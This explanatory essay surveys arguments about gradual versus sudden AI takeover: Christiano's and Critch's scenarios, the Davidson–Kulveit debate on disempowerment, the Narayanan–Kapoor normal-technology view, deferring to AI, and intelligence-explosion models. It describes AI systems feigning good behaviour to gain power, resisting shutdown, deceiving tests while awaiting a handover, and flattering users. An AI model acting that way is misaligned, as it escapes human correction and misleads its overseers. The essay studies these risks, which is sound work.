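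In the second part, some AI systems want influence for its own sake. Training rewards systems for doing their tasks well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to do so, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Any that did emerge would be hard to weed out, because if people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice is the best way for these systems to gain it.

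Some accidents would be visible. An automated company might run off with its investors' money, or an AI police system might resist officials' attempts to shut it down. People would fix these small failures, perhaps so well that they never saw a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them rely less on AI. Finally, during a war, a natural disaster or a big cyberattack, a few systems would fail and cause others to fail. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. Once society could no longer recover from one, influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from the chaos than from further cooperation. People could also lose control quietly. Generals might give an order, see nothing happen, and discover that their attempts to fix the problem depended on the same systems.

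People would therefore lose some control over many years and the rest within days. The point of no return probably comes before the crisis, once society can no longer function without the machines. This ending resembles the treacherous turn, but it requires neither a single dominant AI nor a shared plan. It does require a takeoff slow enough for AI to spread through the economy first. Christiano says that with a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would arise inside one laboratory and look more like the usual story of a sudden takeover. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is also a mixture, in which people go some way down the gradual path before an alignment failure or a much faster takeover.

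Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario also ends abruptly, but it doesn't require any AI system to have goals. Kasirzadeh's paper, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues against the philosopher Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is by nature a single decisive event. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights build up together. To take an invented example, fake videos might destroy trust in elections while unemployment rises and police surveillance makes people afraid to speak. A cyberattack on the power grid that a healthier society would have survived might then bring down the government.

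*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many AI systems together. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. However, society might collapse without any AI ending up in charge, so Kasirzadeh's argument supports gradual catastrophe more directly than gradual takeover.

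### An economy without people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls his version of the gradual story "industrial dehumanisation". He distinguishes the human economy, made up of industries that serve people (health care, farming, education and entertainment), from the machine economy, made up of industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, power supply, manufacturing and freight. Companies could automate the machine industries one at a time, each for ordinary commercial reasons, until robots dig up the metal, factories turn it into more robots and chips, and power stations keep everything running. The machine economy could then grow without people as workers or customers.

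Such an economy could kill people without anyone attacking them. Data centres and factories might outbid farms for land and water, and they could operate in pollution that people can't tolerate. Critch expects pollution, exhausted resources or war to wipe out humanity within about two decades of AGI. Making AI obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the people giving the orders might accept humanity's replacement, an attitude Critch calls successionism.

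Critch's account explains how people who lose their jobs could go on to lose everything else, which the argument about wages leaves open. It also depends on someone continuing to order more mines and power stations, which could be a few rich owners, rival governments in an arms race, or AI systems that control their own budgets. But technology good enough to run a whole industrial economy without people would also make very destructive weapons, so a war or a sudden takeover might well come first.

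### How many decades?

The speed of a gradual takeover depends heavily on how fast AI's share of control grows. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose AI systems decide how to use 1% of the world's wealth today, whoever owns it, and people decide how to use the rest. The assets that people direct grow by 3% a year, and those that AI directs grow faster.

| Yearly growth of AI-directed assets | AI directs 10% after | AI directs half after | AI directs 90% after |
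| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 125 years | 239 years | 353 years |
| 10% | 36 years | 70 years | 103 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 20 years | 29 years |
| 100% | 4 years | 7 years | 10 years |

To reach half of all assets, AI-directed assets must become 99 times larger relative to human-directed ones. If AI-directed assets grow 10% a year and human-directed assets grow 3%, the ratio between them rises about 6.8% a year (1.10 divided by 1.03) and takes about 70 years to increase 99-fold. If AI-directed assets grow 30% a year, the ratio rises about 26% a year and takes about 20 years. A "multi-decade" takeover therefore requires growth within a fairly narrow range. The transfer would take centuries if AI-directed assets grew only slightly faster than the rest, but would finish within about a decade if they doubled every year.

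People would also become richer throughout. At 10% growth, human-directed wealth would be nearly eight times its starting level after 70 years, even though its share would have fallen from 99% to half. People would seem to be firmly in charge for most of that time, since AI would still direct only about a tenth of the world's wealth after 36 years.

Growth of 30% a year is a demanding assumption, because it would multiply AI-directed assets by about 190 in twenty years, and somebody would have to build the factories and power stations. But AI can also gain control of assets that already exist. If both AI-directed and human-directed assets grow by 3% a year, and each year people give AI control of 5% of the assets they still direct, for example by letting it manage their savings, AI would direct half of the world's wealth after about 13 years. The speed of delegation may matter more than the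 speed of AI-driven economic growth.

### Who would own the machines?

Tom Davidson, who wrote the takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, critiques this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes from a couple of days' work. He agrees that people would stop earning wages if AI did all the work, but argues that the income would go to the owners of the chips, robots and companies, who are human. Those owners could have AI invest the money for them and still own it, just as a pensioner still owns savings that an AI manages.

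Even if AI systems earned wages of their own, Davidson thinks people could keep most of the money. Companies can quickly make more chips and run more copies of an AI, so competition would push an AI's wage down to about the cost of the computing it runs on, leaving it nothing to save. If AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the proceeds to people.

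Davidson expects people with money to keep their influence over culture too, because they would still choose what to watch and read. Some would fall for addictive or manipulative content. These people would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were doing well. He accepts that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he can't see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the big AI companies would lose power as well. If their AI systems were honest and did what these leaders wanted, the systems would warn them. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to stop, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

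So Davidson thinks the process would more likely leave power with a few people. He guesses, without a model or data, that total human disempowerment with aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But rentier states do support his view that power would become concentrated, since their rulers have a great deal of influence and their ordinary citizens have little.

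That leaves the case in which AI is slightly misaligned, so that it doesn't try to seize power but doesn't fully serve people's interests either. Davidson doubts that this would last. Companies would have years during the gradual process to set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. If the systems were aligned well enough to help, they would make their successors better aligned, and those would help more. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. Davidson allows that an in-between state could persist if the systems did whatever earned them a good score without trying to solve the real problem, but he thinks people would probably notice.

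### Landlords, kings and taxes

Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in the comments on Davidson's post. Kulveit's main point about property was that it depends on the state. Ownership means little unless courts and police enforce it, and taxes on AI help people only if the government collects them and distributes the money. Davidson replied that people already depend completely on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. In a world without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

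Owning the old sources of wealth may also help little when new ones appear. Duvenaud gives the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the new industrialists. They still missed out on most of the wealth from the Industrial Revolution, and as far as he knows they ended up slightly poorer. A co-author added that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But the aristocrats lost out to other humans, and the rules on investing would keep most AI systems out too. Davidson took these restrictions as one more reason to expect wealth to collect among a few well-placed people.

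A co-author raised a sharper objection to the argument that AI would be too poor to threaten anyone. By the same reasoning, monkeys would have nothing to fear from humans as long as humans kept having children until they could barely feed themselves. Davidson replied that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys, while much of an AI economy would exist to supply people. That is true only as long as people hold the money, and whether they would keep it is the point in dispute.

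Kulveit thinks Davidson's view of culture ignores where people's tastes come from. What people read and watch shapes what they want, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. This influence doesn't require money. Kulveit claims that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, by people with almost no wealth, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. The co-author replied that people already own the companies that produce clickbait, and this hasn't stopped those companies from producing it.

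Kulveit argues that political leaders can hold office without having power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions that they no longer shaped. Davidson wonders why those officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

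Kings are an awkward example of losing power gradually and peacefully. As another commenter noted, Charles I of England was beheaded after trying to overrule Parliament, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI of France was guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, with those precedents in mind. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI seizing some countries by force and the rest then surrendering, which is closer to the usual idea of a takeover. One peaceful influence the commenter described fits a gradual takeover better. The best writers of the time were mostly commoners who argued for giving power to the people, and some aristocrats read them and agreed.

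Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" of how people would eventually be left without even a small share of the wealth. He expects a long, comfortable period first, when goods and services become very cheap and nobody has much reason to push people aside. The danger comes later, once the machine economy has grown perhaps a thousandfold and land or energy runs short. People would then own a huge economy that they neither run nor understand, and would have to hope that their claims on it would still hold.

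Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even with such AI. Davidson disagrees, and would worry much less about it than about AI that seeks power. One co-author thinks the safest systems will be noticeably less capable, so companies that know how to align AI will still deploy less safe systems to compete. Davidson would count that as misalignment. Under either definition, a solution would protect people only if companies could use it and still compete.

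### Davidson's own version of the argument

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the view he was criticising. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, spread across the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are misaligned, and anyone who wants to compete has to use them. In the extreme case, a system gives its user a tiny bit of value and spends more than 99% of its resources on its own goals. People still use it because it puts them ahead of their neighbours, even though humanity as a whole falls behind.

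People then adjust their beliefs to fit the bargain. They decide that AI has a right to pursue its own projects, or that what happens in twenty years is none of their concern. They prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies supply it. Careful people who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Some of them join in and change their beliefs to match.

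In this version, Davidson says, the people at the top don't stop the takeover because there are hundreds of them, they distrust one another and they don't expect to die. Countries would also find it hard to check each other's promises. To confirm that a rival's AI would keep an agreement, a country would need its own AI to inspect the rival's training data and code. The rival would refuse because it would fear that the inspecting AI would reveal its secrets to the other country. A co-author added that even willing partners may fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating.

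Davidson found this coherent but still thought such a large change unlikely, because cultures often change as older people die, and he expects people to live much longer in a world with advanced AI. A co-author replied that old people usually lose influence long before they die, once they stop working and drift away from the places where others make decisions, and that almost everyone would be in this position if AI did the work.

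Davidson then assumed the alignment problem was solved, and the argument held up better than he had expected. Companies might be able to build truthful AI but choose not to, because it would make them look bad and customers would prefer flattery. To avoid admitting this, a company might stop using truthful AI even internally, and its own leaders would then get no warning. But customers will insist on accurate answers wherever they can check them, and an AI trained to be accurate there may be truthful elsewhere too. Employees would also have strong reasons to want an honest system for themselves. Davidson thought these obstacles made the scenario a fairly small threat. A co-author was still not convinced that honest advice would be enough, and asked why today's political leaders so often appoint and listen to bad advisers.

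## The case that slow change leaves people in control

Slow change might also keep people in charge. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people continued to decide how to use them. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but doubt that this has to give it more power. Tom Davidson defends a different idea, that people could hand over most decisions to AI without losing anything important, provided it deserves their trust.

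### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods, such as large language models, from the development of products that use them. Adoption comes later, when people and firms decide to use a product. Diffusion comes last, as organisations, habits and laws adjust to it. For example, a laboratory might release a model in March that can read contracts, and a software company might sell a contract-checking tool by the autumn. A law firm would then have to decide whether to buy the tool, who is responsible for its mistakes and how to train junior lawyers who no longer read contracts. Those decisions could take years, however capable the model is.

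Electricity spread slowly for this kind of reason. It had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Progress is also slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero mastered its games within hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because companies could expand their tests only as fast as safety allowed. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

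Generative AI looks like a counterexample to slow change, since 40% of American adults adopted it within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers reached only 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers cost far more, and that the 40% figure ignores how many hours people spend using AI.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. The objection has some force. People took decades to work out how to arrange factories around electric motors, and the motors couldn't help with the planning. AI could help plan its own adoption. This history is therefore good evidence of a delay, but weaker evidence that the delay will last for decades.

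### Control without approving every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Many people have a chance to impose conditions on AI after it is developed and before it affects society.

They doubt that safety can be left to the AI's own good values. They also reject having a person approve every action, because that person will either start approving everything without checking or lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from safety engineering and computer security. For example, a hospital that uses an AI to pay its bills could give it access to a single account, let staff reverse any payment for two days, stop it automatically if spending doubles, and have outsiders audit it every year. Nobody would have to check each bill,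 but people could still stop the system and undo most of what it had done.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and telling them exactly what to do. They think market forces will drive most of this change, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Self-driving cars are their best evidence. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

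With social media, by contrast, many people blame recommendation algorithms for harming society, but it is hard to prove which algorithm caused which harm. Companies therefore had less reason to be careful, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some uses of AI will resemble social media. A gradual loss of control would probably resemble it too, since there would be no crash and no obvious culprit.

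They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that won debates or raised money for charity would not refute the claim about persuasion, because people often change their opinions or give money willingly. If AI could talk people into almost anything, human supervisors would be a poor safeguard.

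Firms usually test a system on small jobs before they trust it with important ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this would expose an AI that misunderstood its orders. But a misaligned AI waiting for a chance to seize power would pass every such test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by looking inside a system and by using other AI. They leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a serious gap, because a government that fears losing a war has a strong reason to adopt AI before it is sure it can control it.

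### The 2026 restatement

Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved closer to people who expect rapid progress. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, calls AI transformative and predicts that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They now take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In their 2025 essay, they had called this possible but thought a gradual increase in automation more likely. The concession weakens their case less than it might seem to, because they had already claimed in that essay that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved.

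Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In medicine, AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials take years. They also see AI improving rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, with a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly, and better models might soon do well on it. The length of clinical trials is stronger evidence, because a more capable model doesn't make a patient's body respond sooner.

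But they don't want to preserve every delay. They ask whether computer simulations could replace part of drug testing, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars. If simulations cut a trial from eight years to two, patients would get the drug sooner, but regulators would have six fewer years to notice a mistake. So their case for human control depends on institutions that can respond quickly as well as on slow change. That is why they call for serious reforms and more resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working.

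### When AI companies are the first users

Much depends on where powerful AI comes from. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, in which research advances through contact with real-world use. An AI company can get some of that contact by using its models on its own research. It has the models before anyone else, it can use its own data, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. It avoids most of the obstacles that delay hospitals and law firms. In May 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

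Narayanan argued in September 2026 that giving tasks to AI is different from making faster progress. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

Narayanan thinks people need this human bottleneck to stay in control. He accepts that the balance could break under "full" recursive self-improvement, when AI development runs as a closed loop. He thinks governments should regulate that loop rather than the amount of computing power a company uses. He also quotes OpenAI's warning that people could lose practical control of AI development if they no longer understand the research.

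This concession matters because slow adoption in hospitals and law firms won't keep people in charge of the loop if it closes inside a company. Somebody would have to enforce a rule against closing it, and outsiders may find such a rule difficult to enforce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that when METR, an evaluation group, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but the public can't check them against the redacted evidence.

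Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A brilliant system in a laboratory, for example, has no factories and no legal authority. But their reply is partly advice, because they say that these limits should lie outside the system as well as that they do. External limits offer less protection against an AI that breaks into other computers or wins over officials, as in Kokotajlo's scenarios. Slow adoption would help against such an AI only if computer security and government held up in the meantime.

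### Handing decisions to AI that deserves trust

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says that even Narayanan expects chief executives to leave most or all of their big decisions to AI, and it doubts that such a technology should be called normal. Davidson goes further and argues that people might be better off if they gave up control.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand over control to aligned AI, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might deal with complicated dangers much better. Letting humans decide could then reasonably seem like a security risk, much like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The paper supports handing over control only with strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Without that evidence, it favors having a human own any company that AI runs.

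Davidson and his critics mean different things by control. For Davidson, people are in control if decisions are good for them and are the ones they would have wanted, whoever makes them. For his critics, control is the power to overrule a system, replace it or take a decision back. Narayanan and Kapoor have this second kind in mind when they recommend that people be able to reverse what AI does. Suppose one town has an excellent AI mayor that nobody can remove, and another has a mediocre one that voters can switch off. People in the first town have more control by Davidson's standard, but none by his critics' standard.

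In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that disagreements about existential risk from AI came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. The dispute over how fast AI will spread fits this pattern, so time should help to settle it. Forecasts can't fully settle the dispute over handover, because it is also about what control is for.

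Davidson's standard has to specify when people's wishes count. If AI shapes what people read for thirty years, they might endorse almost anything by the end. Using their wishes from before the handover would avoid this, but it would ignore any later change of mind, even one made for good reasons. A commenter on Davidson's post is more hopeful, arguing that Voltaire persuaded aristocrats partly because he was right about a lot of things, so AI writers in open competition might persuade people to give up power only when they should. That would require good arguments to spread better than flattering ones.

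### A handover that nobody can undo

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes a partial handover, in which people give AI some tasks and keep control of others. But it is mainly about nearly full handover, in which AI develops its own successors, manages other risks and makes strategic decisions. Redwood Research expects avoiding nearly full handover to become increasingly uncompetitive as AI gets more capable.

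When AI develops its own successors, the people who approve the handover can test only the first of them. Suppose each new system has a 1% chance of having goals that no longer match what people want. After fifty generations, the chance that this has happened at least once is about 40% (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 50). A failure is only a setback if people can notice it and go back to the previous version; otherwise, one may be enough to lose everything. Davidson expects well-aligned systems to make their successors better aligned. If that halved the risk with each generation, from 1% to 0.5% and so on, the total would never exceed about 2%. Nobody knows whether a constant or a falling risk is closer to the truth.

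Good behaviour before the handover doesn't prove that an AI is safe, because a misaligned AI might be waiting for the handover to act. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests that developers might be able to detect such a plan by running a varied group of AI systems that check one another, partly with lie detection that looks inside the systems. The proposal is tentative, and it would have to work before people gave up the power to correct a mistake.

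People who delay a permanent handover of power to AI can usually still make it a year later, but they can't reverse it once it's made. Such a handover could still turn out well, as other irreversible choices have. Refusing one can also have permanent consequences, for example if human leaders start a nuclear war that a wiser system would have prevented. It makes sense to wait as long as another year of testing would reduce the risk by more than the delay adds to it.

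Davidson also questions whether a handover would be permanent. He finds it puzzling that people would never coordinate to take back control if AI doesn't seek power. But even if AI were willing to step aside, people would have to agree to take over and still be able to govern without it. One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks leaders might not want control back, and might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for the next hundred years and AI does as it pleases after that.

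## Whether AI that does AI research makes a sudden jump likely

Most current arguments for a fast takeoff rely on a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the methods companies use to build AI, and the better AI improves those methods faster. The loop needs no new chips or factories, so it could run inside a single company. But it doesn't have to end in a jump, because each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas and leaves harder problems. Progress speeds up only if AI's research ability improves enough to more than offset the added difficulty.

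### When the loop speeds itself up

In this kind of model, software quality means how much work a given set of chips can do. If it doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Doubling the research makes the software about 2.8 times as good if r is 1.5 (2 to the power of 1.5), but only about 1.6 times as good if r is 0.7.

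Suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips. Each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers now do the work, which halves the time it takes. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

At r = 1.5, each doubling needs about 1.59 times as much research as the last and takes about 0.79 times as long. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.8 and the third 3.8. Even if the doublings continued forever, their times would add up to 6 / (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the last and takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress keeps slowing.

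| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The second doubling takes | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Software is 32 times as good after | 59 months | 30 months | 20 months |
| Software is 1,024 times as good after | 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |

The idealised series at r = 1.5 fits infinitely many doublings into 29 months, which no real company could do. A program's efficiency has some limit, and a company needs time to train each new model. The value of r would probably also fall as good ideas ran out, so the loop might go through five or ten doublings quickly and then slow down. Five doublings would still let the same chips do the work of 32 times as many.

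A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast period either. When AI takes over from a few thousand human researchers, the amount of research done each day rises at once, and progress jumps to a higher speed. Progress then starts to slow because, with r below 1, the speed-up doesn't sustain itself.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. For example, if software quality doubled every eight months while research doubled every year, r would be 1.5. Software improvement is fairly easy to measure, for instance by how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old result. Research is much harder to measure because it includes experiments as well as people's time, and experiments have grown enormously. If counting experiments showed that research in the example doubled every six months,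 r would be only 0.75.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) judged it quite plausible that the loop would be strong enough to speed itself up. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 only 0.6 times as long. The range therefore includes both a loop that fizzles out almost immediately and one that leads to an explosion.

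### Whether scarce computing power would stop it

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company has ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each one gets a tenth of the computing power for experiments. The extra researchers could partly make up for this by choosing better experiments, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping bad runs early, but nobody knows how much this would help.

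Economists measure how easily one research input, such as labour, can replace another, such as computing power. The table uses this measure to show how much faster research would go if labour grew and computing power stayed the same, assuming for simplicity that both count equally at the start.

| Research labour | Labour replaces chips freely | Labour partly replaces chips | Chips are a strong bottleneck |
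| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 50.5 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 500.5 times | 32 times | 3.8 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 4 times |

If research labour grows by a factor of L and can partly replace chips, research becomes √L times as fast. If chips are a strong bottleneck, it becomes (½ × L^−0.5 + ½)^−2 times as fast, which stays below four however many AI researchers there are.

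This changes the condition for an explosion. If research speed grows only with the square root of labour, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − ½) times as long as the last, so r has to exceed 2 rather than 1. At r = 1.5, the loop that looked explosive would slow down, each doubling taking 12% longer than the last. With a strong bottleneck, the loop eventually slows down whatever the value of r.

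However, better software may reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that size. This helps only if small experiments remain useful. Some methods may prove useful only in very large training runs, which would still need more chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two versions of the economic model to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily replace computing power in the basic version, but could not do so easily in the version that allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI models. The same data can therefore support either side, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the size of the best models.

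### Davidson's 2023 model and its successor

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model combined many of these uncertainties in one simulation. It predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them. The model ranked AI systems by "effective compute", the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better software. GPT-4 took about 10^24 calculations. The model assumed a median of 10^35 for human-level AI, a hundred billion times as many. Davidson thought that going from 20% of jobs to 100% would most likely take about 10,000 times as much effective compute, but could take anywhere from ten to a billion times as much.

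Companies in the model close this gap by spending more money, buying better chips and improving their software, while AI does a growing share of the research. In one rough calculation, doubling software quality takes four million researcher-years by the time AGI arrives. But the chips that trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies of it, which would do that much work in less than a month if they could all work in parallel. The full model includes the strong bottleneck from the table above but still produces a fast takeoff, partly because investors also pay for far more chips.

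The model forecast that investment in AI would surge around 2034 and that human-level AI would arrive around 2043. The surge came much sooner, so the model is now mainly of historical interest. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model has largely replaced it in this debate. The newer model treats automating coding and improving research judgement as separate steps, and uses measured trends in what AI can do. METR reported in February 2026 that one of its researchers had published a simplified version, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research.

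### Longer tasks

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known of these trends. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

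A doubling time that keeps shrinking would be evidence of a feedback loop that is gaining strength, while a constant one would only mean fast progress. The doubling time has shrunk. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the rate from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. But better training methods could also have shortened the doubling time, whether people or AI discovered them.

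Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid growth on METR's chart may partly reflect a range of task lengths in which longer tasks are only slightly harder.

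The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in METR's human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Long horizons are especially uncertain because METR had few long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

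Most of these tasks also have answers that a program can check, which makes it easy to train AI on similar ones. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a normal part of AI research, so AI would need to be able to do it to run the research loop without people.

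AI can outscore human experts on a research test without being able to automate a laboratory. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems where human experts score 1, the best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later. People continued to do much of the research after AI passed the expert score. Epoch AI points out that these problems have quick feedback and few things going on at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

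None of these tests measures whether an AI could take control of anything. A person chooses the task and decides when it is finished, and an AI that can work alone for 27 hours may have no goals beyond that task. The ability to do long tasks matters for a takeover mainly because an AI that can carry out a weeks-long plan needs less human help, whether the plan is its user's or its own.

### Research inside OpenAI

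Companies' own records give a better picture of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March. The results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

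This doesn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and still have to find out which results are wrong. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected mistakes, it would succeed only 2% of the time at a 46% success rate, and 31% of the time at 79%. With a person checking each step, the same agents could save a lot of work. The doubling since March is good evidence of rapid improvement, but two figures can't show whether it is accelerating.

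Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these records to argue that the popular forecasts are far too aggressive. He converts scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR-style time horizons, counting only tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. This method implies that the best AI in September 2026 should have handled 26.7-hour tasks. From OpenAI's records, Naam estimates a horizon of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. His estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

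The gap is too large to ignore, but an 80% threshold may exaggerate it. Real requests are sometimes vague or impossible, but testers remove such tasks from a benchmark. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies. His comparison is strong evidence against reading METR's hours as the length of ordinary jobs that AI can do unsupervised.

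### Choosing the right experiment

If computing power for experiments is scarce, AI that chooses better experiments is more useful than AI that writes code faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure this skill on its own. It divides "research taste" into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two.

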